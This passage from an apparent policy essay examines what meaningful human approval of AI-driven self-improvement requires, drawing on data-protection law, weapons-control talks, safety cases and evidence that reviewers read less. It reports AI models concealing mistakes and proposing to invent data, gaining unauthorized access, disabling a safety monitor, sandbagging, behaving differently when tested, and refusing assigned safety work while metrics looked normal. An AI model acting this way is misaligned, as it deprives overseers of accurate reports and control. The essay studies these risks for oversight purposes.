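Other passages point more clearly towards an outside approver. The Global Call's organisers expect national regulators to license advanced AI systems. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks frontier developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross lines like the Beijing ones. The outside body's role here is to check compliance, which still depends on what approval means. If an employee's signature counts as approval, the developer can satisfy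 the authority by producing one.

Even an employee's signature may help, because it makes a particular person responsible. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automated advice. The effect probably weakens when one person answers for the work of hundreds of agents. It also depends on whether anyone can later find out who signed, and neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call's example requires a name or a record. Huxiu's article does call for experiment logs that nobody can alter and clear responsibility for the people involved.

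The remaining premise, that staff consent to everything, has less evidence behind it than it seems to. Approval is part of the definition of the level at which Claude "leads", and nobody has published a count of how many outputs a person deliberately accepted. The premise is also likely to become less true. A computer science professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that once AI can run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process. Cherny describes Anthropic's next stage of AI adoption as one in which Claude itself starts most of the agents.

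If companies ask for human consent now but later stop, the approval clause has no effect today and begins to bind when they stop. Some supporters might accept that, since a red line is meant to be in place before anyone reaches it. But the clause would not work this way on the weakest reading, which requires only that a person started the process. If a person starts one agent, which starts fifty others, which start a thousand, that first consent covers everything that follows unless it has limits.

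### Vagueness as the price of agreement

The drafters may have had good reason to leave "approval" undefined. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and leave the definition of those lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They made a similar choice when they left out the word "extinction". One of them explained in the comments under the announcement that most heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text that contained it.

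Other appeals have taken the same approach. Fortune called the July 2026 letter from AI company staff "notably careful and slightly vague". The letter asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so people at rival companies could sign it without agreeing on the pace. A phrase like "without human approval" may similarly get rivals to accept that humans should decide before they argue about which humans.

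The drawback is that the organisers also want red lines to be "clear and verifiable", and this one is neither until someone defines approval. One commenter on the announcement complained that almost none of the examples were lines, only bad things that AI might do. In a treaty, one government could take the clause to mean that an employee must start the research, and permit the first four test cases, while another could take it to mean that an independent body must approve each step, and permit none of the five. Both could sign in good faith, and they might discover the disagreement only when one accused the other of breaking the treaty.

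## How other fields of law test whether a human decision was real

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a rule much like the approval clause. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Regulators and judges treat this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. The word "solely" creates the same loophole as "without human approval", since a company could try to escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm".

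The EU's national privacy regulators, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, warned in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The regulators also wanted companies to record how much humans take part and at what stage.

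They accepted that the volume of work can make human involvement impossible. For example, a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Article 22 has an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, provided the company offers safeguards such as the right to have a human step in. The employer can then admit that a machine made the decision. An approval clause has no such exception, so a developer with more changes than its staff can review has to slow down or pretend that a human approved them.

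### The SCHUFA judgment

The best-known test of Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a woman, "OQ", after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

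According to the German court that referred the case, a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that where lenders draw "strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, so Article 22 applies to the agency even though the bank formally decides on the loan. Otherwise the agency could say that it only did preparatory work, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't have the details.

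As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, this argument depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, and another court could find that a different lender does weigh other evidence. The principle still applies well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner drew the comparison with AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

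By the same reasoning, if a manager accepts nearly everything that AI agents propose, the agents' proposals are the real decisions. But the manager may be accepting the proposals because they are good, especially if the agents discard the bad ones first. The court did not need to distinguish this from automatic acceptance, because Article 22 covers accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones. The difference matters for an approval clause, since a reviewer who accepts 99 sound proposals and stops the one dangerous one has done the job.

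### Human control over weapons

Arms control uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for a real human decision. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. (The name refers to a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, not to the GDPR.) The group argued that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer tells them to, with no awareness of the situation, is not really in control. By 2016 it had listed what control needs: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the phrase in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

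The United States has preferred a looser standard. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials say the level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander's decision to launch a weapon can be enough even if nobody approves each target. This is like approving a month of AI research at the start without reviewing the individual changes.

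The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what makes control meaningful in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

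Neither condition requires anyone to consent to a particular act. A system could therefore be under meaningful human control without step-by-step approval, and a person could approve an act by a system that nobody controls. For AI research, tracking would mean that agents drop a promising training method if it has a side effect their managers would not accept, and a signed approval is not evidence that they would do so.

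UN negotiators have spent years on wording of this kind. In March 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), their draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". By August it also included specific measures for putting control into practice and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep this detail and said that testing and predictability were essential to meaningful human control.

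The final text left out much of the detail. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, describes nearly 15 hours of revisions on the last day of the September talks. The American and Russian delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a requirement that humans review AI-selected military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch noted that the references to explainability and traceability were also removed. The text still calls for human control and judgment, but a United Nations transcript records Turkey's delegation saying that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

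The definition of the weapons covers systems "capable of" attacking without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, read literally, this could include separate parts of a network merely because they can contribute to an attack. A ban worded like the Beijing statement, on systems "able" to improve themselves, could similarly cover a coding tool that only becomes part of an improvement loop when someone connects it to other tools.

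*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the 128 states in the weapons convention could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They gave experts two years to draw up rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but left open whether the rules will bind anyone. The talks are discouraging for those who hope that governments will first accept a vague approval clause and define "approval" later, because governments kept the general phrase and deleted much of what would have let an outsider check it.

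### Oversight that people cannot perform

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

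The Act comes closest to an approval clause in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not cover it and can only serve as a model for an approval clause.

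Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that people can do what such rules require. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

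His evidence suggests that people who can overrule an algorithm don't necessarily do so in the right cases. Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, but typically in harmful ways. They detain more people, and in several studies they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

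More seriously, Green argues that oversight rules can make things worse. They give governments a reason to adopt a faulty algorithm, since a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the human doesn't, a junior official gets the blame instead of whoever built or bought the system. Under an approval clause, a developer could similarly present a dangerous RSI research programme as safe because a person approves each result, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

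One reply is that the evidence is mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Results also depend on working conditions. An engineer with a week to test a new training method is in a better position to catch errors than a police officer watching a live camera feed.

A stronger reply comes from Green's own proposal. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. He would shift the emphasis to an earlier stage, where an agency has to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until this justification had passed a public, democratic review. This is also approval, but of the whole system. His argument is therefore a strong objection to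 asking employees to approve thousands of AI-written changes one at a time, but a much weaker one to asking a well-informed body to approve a few major ones.

### Five conditions for a real decision

These rules and debates have different purposes, but their accounts of what a person needs to make a real decision are similar.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person can change the outcome | Article 22 guidelines; AI Act |
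| Competence | The person can judge this kind of question | Article 22 guidelines; AI Act |
| Information | The person knows what the decision depends on and can interpret the system's output | Article 22 guidelines; Article 14; weapons talks |
| Time | The person can consider the matter before anything takes effect | Article 36's account of control |
| A live option to refuse | Saying no is a practical possibility, and the system then stops | SCHUFA, by implication; Article 14 |

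In case 3, a manager signs off on a training method that agents developed over a month. If the company will not use the method without a signature, the manager probably has authority over it, but not over any tools the agents had already changed. The manager is also likely to have competence, at least for now, because a research manager knows the field, whereas a loan officer has no particular knowledge of how a credit agency calculates its scores.

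It is harder to judge whether the manager has enough information. The bank in SCHUFA generally lacked the details behind the score, while the manager's company can keep every log and every line of code. In practice, though, the manager will mostly read a summary, probably written by the agents that developed the method. Article 22 was not designed for this situation, because a credit score, even a wrong one, does not come with a persuasive case for accepting it.

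The amount of work also makes time a problem. If 300 agents run around the clock for 30 days, they produce 216,000 hours of work. A manager who spent a full working month of 160 hours on the review would have to cover 1,350 hours of agent work per hour. The manager doesn't need to retrace all of it, because checking a result is often easier than finding it. A short experiment might show that the method trains a more capable model, but it is less likely to show what else the method changes. Unlike a soldier, the manager can usually take another week to decide.

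Whether the manager can really refuse depends on what would happen after a refusal. The company has already paid for a month of computing, and a competitor may be close to the same discovery. If a more senior person has overruled every earlier refusal, the manager has no real power to refuse. An inspector could look for such a pattern, much as the German court did with the banks. But banks handle many similar loan applications, while a major new training method may be the only one of its kind that year, and a test based on "almost all cases" is of little use when there has been only one.

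The comparison with data protection also fails for a more basic reason: a new training method singles nobody out, so there is no obvious claimant to question whether the manager's decision was real. OQ knew that a lender had turned her down, and she could complain to a regulator and then go to court. A lender can also reverse its decision more easily than a developer can.

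## What an approver would have to establish about an AI-designed improvement

A bank employee who reviews a loan decision knows roughly which facts matter, such as the applicant's income and debts. Nobody has agreed on a similar list for a training method that AI agents designed. At a minimum, someone who has to consent to an improvement step would need answers to five questions:

1. What changed, and which people or AI systems changed it?
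2. What can the new model do that the old one could not?
3. Have its aims or its honesty shifted?
4. Did anyone, human or AI, sabotage the work or falsify its results?
5. Can the company reverse the step if it turns out badly?

New abilities matter even if the improvement works as intended, because criminals can misuse a well-behaved model. Sabotage could make all the approver's other answers wrong. Reversibility affects how sure the approver has to be, since a mistake the company can undo in an afternoon calls for less evidence than one it can't undo.

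### The "bare minimum" proposal

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to fill the gap in the Beijing wording. It came from a two-day workshop that the Safe AI Forum organised for 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. The paper notes that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". It defines two thresholds and recommends safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching each one.

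A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". The test is whether the developer's productivity would fall more if it stopped using AI agents in its software research than if it laid off half its software engineers and researchers.

This definition measures how much a company depends on agents, not who makes the decisions, so a company could cross the threshold while its engineers still approved every change. Published figures on the share of code that AI writes don't show which companies have crossed it, because they don't measure how much a company would lose without its agents.

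Threshold Two is the point at which agents "can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities". Agents cross it if they can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human assistance, and Clymer and colleagues define each part:

- **Rapidly:** for example, within one year.
- **Catastrophic capabilities:** enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths.
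- **Little compute:** less than 100 times what developers at the frontier use for training at the time.
- **Little human assistance:** no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

The compute limit is generous, since "little" could mean dozens of frontier training runs. Clymer and colleagues think agents may never cross this threshold if better software alone doesn't produce such rapid gains. They propose no metric for the threshold because they found it hard to specify in advance what evidence would predict a jump in ability.

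The main danger at Threshold One is sabotage. An agent with misaligned goals might plant dangerous knowledge in the training data it generates, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour by a model it is evaluating. It might also use computing power meant for experiments to study how to evade the company's monitors. At Threshold Two, the worry is that governments and safety teams can't keep up, and that a stolen or escaped model could go on improving outside the developer's control.

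The paper makes four recommendations:

1. By Threshold One, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and make sure they are safe, even when agents do much of this work.
2. By Threshold One, they should also have robust tools to detect agents "egregiously misusing compute", for instance by starting unauthorized training runs.
3. By Threshold Two, they should rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that come from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems used only inside the company.
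4. By Threshold Two, they should have enough security to keep outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a developer that crosses one doesn't have to stop. They mean the thresholds as deadlines for preparation, which they expect to take more than two years for most safety practices.

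These recommendations fill only part of the gap. None of them names an approver or requires consent before a change is made, and a tool that detects an unauthorized training run may do so after the run has started. They also apply to a developer's operations as a whole, so they don't settle whether a manager should accept a particular change.

The first recommendation is the most useful for approval because it describes what people need to know, though it doesn't settle whether reviewers have that knowledge. It comes with a warning that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. In case 3, where a manager signs off on a month of agent research, this would rule out relying on a summary that the agents wrote.

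### How a safety case works

The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on developers. A developer can meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks one overall claim into narrower claims, each with its own evidence. The approver checks each claim and withholds consent if the evidence for any of them is missing or inadequate. By contrast, a developer that only has to pass a list of tests never has to explain why those tests would catch the most serious dangers.

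Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, an assessment of the new models' behaviour, and an examination of the process that trained them. It is less confident about the training process, which it concludes was only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment.

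Anthropic doesn't present its risk report as proof that its models are safe enough. In a pilot version, it said it chose the title "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk". A safety case for approval would need such a level. Otherwise, the developer and the approver could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

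Outsiders can also test the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

### A safety case for a month of agent research

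Suppose the manager in case 3 asks for a safety case before signing. Its overall claim might be that the company can train its next model with the new method, and use that model for research, while keeping the chance of a catastrophe below an agreed level. That claim would depend on five narrower ones, one for each question above.

| Claim | Evidence the company could offer | What tests could support in late 2026 |
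|---|---|---|
| The record of changes is complete | Logs, code history, accounts of computing use | Most of it, especially for large training runs |
| The company knows the new model's dangerous abilities | Ability tests, trials with staff | That the model has an ability, but rarely that it lacks one |
| The model's aims and honesty are no worse | Behavioural audits, study of the model's internal workings | The absence of obvious problems, but not of subtle ones |
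| Nobody sabotaged the work or falsified results | Code review, repeat experiments by a separate team | The main result, but not the absence of hidden side effects |
| The company can reverse the step | Saved copies of the old model, a rehearsed rollback | Most of it before anyone uses the new model, much less afterwards |

The manager would need to see this case twice, because the full-size model doesn't exist when the agents propose their method and the first evidence can only come from small trial models. These may be a poor guide. Anthropic found that its agents' method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to production scale, and it lists sudden changes in ability or behaviour with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment. The manager's company would therefore have to update the case after the full training run and before anyone put the model to work.

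The company owns the computers, so it can keep detailed logs of changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracing which changes AI systems propose, which ones developers accept, what independent checks found, and where later systems reuse the results. Finding the important events in so many records is harder than keeping them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of records that existed for months before anyone noticed what was in them. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic identified only in August, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about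 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The manager should also prefer raw logs to the agents' own notes. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, put instructions to conceal mistakes into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". According to OpenAI, the model often followed these instructions.

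**New abilities.** Tests can show improvement if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Models now score so close to the maximum that these tests can't show further improvement.

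A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. The testers may have given the model the wrong tools, or the model may have performed badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Even experts with good access can remain unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

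The case for approval is weakest on the model's aims and honesty, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

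A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from one task, and the author calls it very tentative. Still, if a new training method appears to make a model more honest, the approver has to ask whether the method has only made the model better at recognising tests.

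Checking the training data doesn't solve this problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In experiments on small models, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with little effect in one dataset can do harm in another. An approver who reviews each batch of data separately could therefore miss a problem that appears only when the company combines the batches.

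Even a training method that agents design to make models safer can leave these questions open. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents designed such methods, and human safety researchers proposed their own for comparison. Anthropic cautioned that the agents' methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. It also hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is the next step in RSI.

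A developer might try to fill the gap by pointing to its good record with earlier models. This is reasonable when the new model resembles the old ones, but in case 3 the training method has changed. The argument also becomes partly circular, because if the old model had a hidden flaw, its good record was misleading, and that same model helped design the new method.

**Sabotage and false results.** A separate team can expose an invented result by repeating the main experiment with its own code, but this wouldn't show what else the method does. The nine routes to sabotage listed in METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's pilot report include poisoning the training data of future models and hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. An agent could do either and still produce a method that trains more capable models.

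Anthropic trained models to sabotage its work in overt ways and found that auditors could expose them. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead disabled the monitor's misalignment detection by making the functions return empty results. Anthropic left subtler kinds of sabotage to future research.

Performance metrics may reveal little about what AI agents are doing, as another incident in *Deviant Machines* shows. Anthropic had asked Claude agents to invent new misalignment techniques for a safety experiment. One agent declined and recorded its discomfort, and later agents that shared its notebook declined too. The metrics looked normal, and staff didn't notice for three days. The refusal may have been well meant, but a manager who looked only at the metrics would have wrongly believed the agents were doing the work.

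**Reversibility.** Before the new model does any work, the company can delete it and keep the old one. After a month of use, the new model may have written code, produced training data and built tools that other systems now rely on. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* identifies this reuse across successive versions as a feature of automated AI research. To undo the step, the company would have to find everything the model had contributed, which depends on having a record of the changes. If the model has copied itself to computers outside the company, a rollback will not remove those copies.

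On this evidence, a careful manager could approve a small trial, and perhaps a full training run in isolation. The case for letting the finished model do research is much weaker, because it depends on claims about its aims and whether it would sabotage the work, which current tests can't establish.

### Do human-designed models meet this standard?

A developer could object that no existing model meets this standard, whether people or an AI designed it. People don't fully understand the effects of training methods they invented. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind investigated why some versions of the company's Gemini model became confused about dates or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the teacher model whose answers Gemini had learned from. But removing bad examples often failed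 to remove a trait, and they couldn't identify exactly which data caused it.

If approvers applied the standard only to AI-designed methods, they might reject a careful method proposed by agents while accepting a riskier one proposed by an engineer. A human designer could also commit sabotage, and Clymer and colleagues include rogue employees among the dangers.

The objection is right about abilities and aims. A dangerous ability is equally dangerous whoever designed the training method, so an approver should ask the same questions about a human-designed model. Nobody can answer them about human-designed models either, but that doesn't show that the questions are unreasonable. It is a reason to worry about those models too.

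The case for asking more of AI-designed work is stronger for sabotage and record-keeping. In case 3, the same agents may design the method, run the experiments and write the summary. If they are copies of one model, they may share a flaw that affects all three steps. Human researchers also make mistakes and sometimes cheat, but the members of a human team are less likely to share a hidden flaw. The approver therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agents, such as a replication by people who didn't use the agents' code.

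A developer might accept this and propose, as a compromise, that an AI-designed step be no riskier than a comparable human-designed one. This standard is fairer and much easier to meet, but it applies to each step separately. In RSI, the steps build on each other, and small risks add up. If each step has an independent probability *p* of introducing a serious flaw that nobody detects, the probability of at least one such flaw in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per step, the probability is about 18% after 20 steps. To keep it below 5% over those 20 steps, the approver would have to establish that the risk of each step was below about 0.26%, whereas Anthropic's own argument about hidden misalignment uses grades such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

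## Whether the people who approve understand what they approve

An approver could receive a complete safety case and still be unable to follow it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and their main concern is the volume of AI-written work. AI safety researchers have long worried about output too advanced for any expert to understand. Bodkin and colleagues expect that, well before that point, there will be too much output for anyone to read, even if each piece is comprehensible. A flaw that nobody notices can end up in a trained model, and removing it may require retraining the model.

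Taken literally, "meaningless" is too strong. A research director who signs off on a training method because a trusted engineer has studied it is acting reasonably, and companies worked this way long before AI. But the director is relying on the engineer to understand the method. If the engineer only read the agents' summary, neither person's approval adds anything to what the agents already claimed. A more defensible version of the argument is that at least one responsible person must understand the change, and the signer must have good reason to trust that person.

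### What AI assistance does to understanding

Worries about losing such people are older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the overseers' skills decline. Later research on automation bias included the 1996 experiments mentioned earlier, in which Mosier and colleagues found that accountability made people check more. But checking only helps if the person would recognise an error.

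Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI assistance weakens that ability. They recruited 52 software developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The assistant could write correct solutions to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

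The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% difference (*p* = 0.01). The gap, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, was widest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code badly need. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

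The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The AI group understood the code less well, but a manager who looked only at the finished code would have preferred that group.

Developers in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
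|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

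These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. But if the pattern holds in larger studies, an engineer can let AI write the code and still understand it by spending a few extra minutes asking questions.

Developers are often positive about learning with AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. They described learning new skills with AI, and about 37% of the answers described work the person previously couldn't do. But the survey relies on the developers' own accounts, and people doing work they couldn't do before may not be able to judge the result well.

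Researchers at frontier developers know their field much better than Shen and Tamkin's participants knew Trio, but a training method that agents devised last week is new to these researchers too. They also work with agents rather than a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because people no longer have to work out what to ask.

### Signs that people are reading less

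Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's changes. In 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that do AI work, they compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The amount of code that the median regular contributor submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

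The share of changes that a second person reviewed hardly moved, staying at roughly 80% for changes with no trace of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more contributors.

Reviewers did leave fewer comments. In early 2024, they left about four per thousand lines of code in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to roughly 1.8 for changes without traces of AI (46% of the early 2024 level) and 1.4 for changes with such traces (36%).

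Human review was least common for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, typically with automation tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but fewer than 30% by the end of the study period. Over the same time, the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understand less. Contributors were submitting almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have been working as hard as before but giving each line less attention. Good code also needs fewer comments, and the line counts include automatically generated files. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can show an auditor where to look but can't establish whether anyone understood the code. Open-source projects may also differ from frontier developers' private work.

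Some staff at those companies describe the change more bluntly. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that there was "really no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the company's Astra model, but thought people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. Daniel Selsam, also of OpenAI, warned in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and said he barely looks at raw code himself. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's own report described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

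Three people are too few to generalize from, and Selsam was arguing that AI development is dangerous. But they were describing their own workplaces, and according to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce.

The pressure on reviewers to read less is likely to grow. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* describes a similar problem in ordinary software companies, where a junior engineer can now generate code faster than a senior engineer can check it. A company in that position can slow down, or it can let people approve code while reading less and less of it.

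### How much understanding is enough

A rule that requires understanding needs a minimum, since nobody understands everything about a large system. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose one that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least a person must understand about a task to oversee it meaningfully while AI does much of the work. Someone above the threshold can do three things:

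- **Verify:** find errors and unsupported steps in output that sounds convincing.
- **Reconstruct:** work out the reasoning behind the output under time pressure and without an AI summary.
- **Recognise limits:** notice when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop the work or refer it to someone else.

Being strong in one of these abilities doesn't make up for lacking another. The standard doesn't require people to be able to do the whole task by hand. A programmer can forget the exact syntax of a language, for example, but must know what assumptions a program depends on and how it could fail.

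Even a careful, sceptical person can lose the ability to take over from a machine after years of work that never required them to reconstruct what it did. This differs from automation bias, in which a person defers to the machine but may still be able to take over in an emergency.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. As long as the AI works well, it makes up for whatever people have forgotten, and nothing seems wrong. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed and discover that they can't. More reliable AI could make this worse, because people get less practice when failures are rare.

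The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure where the threshold lies or demonstrate a sudden collapse. Whether the decline is sudden or gradual matters for approval, because a regulator could see a gradual decline coming, while every routine approval would look fine before a sudden collapse.

Lin and colleagues recommend periodically testing people without AI, such as by planting a bug in a program and asking the responsible person to diagnose it. If people can't pass, the organisation should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role or give responsibility to someone more capable. On the strong reading of the approval clause, the work would also have to wait until someone could validly approve it.

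### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of this kind with consequences for failing it. They know of no published safety regime that makes frontier developers show that their staff understand the research before it continues. Their comprehension audit is an oral examination, much like a thesis defence, on a single contribution:

1. Auditors with expert technical knowledge spend time inside the company learning its systems. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do this.
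2. The auditors select a contribution because it is important or novel, because something suggests that people paid it little attention, or at random. They study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice. The company chooses who attends, but the auditors can summon anyone else who played a material role.
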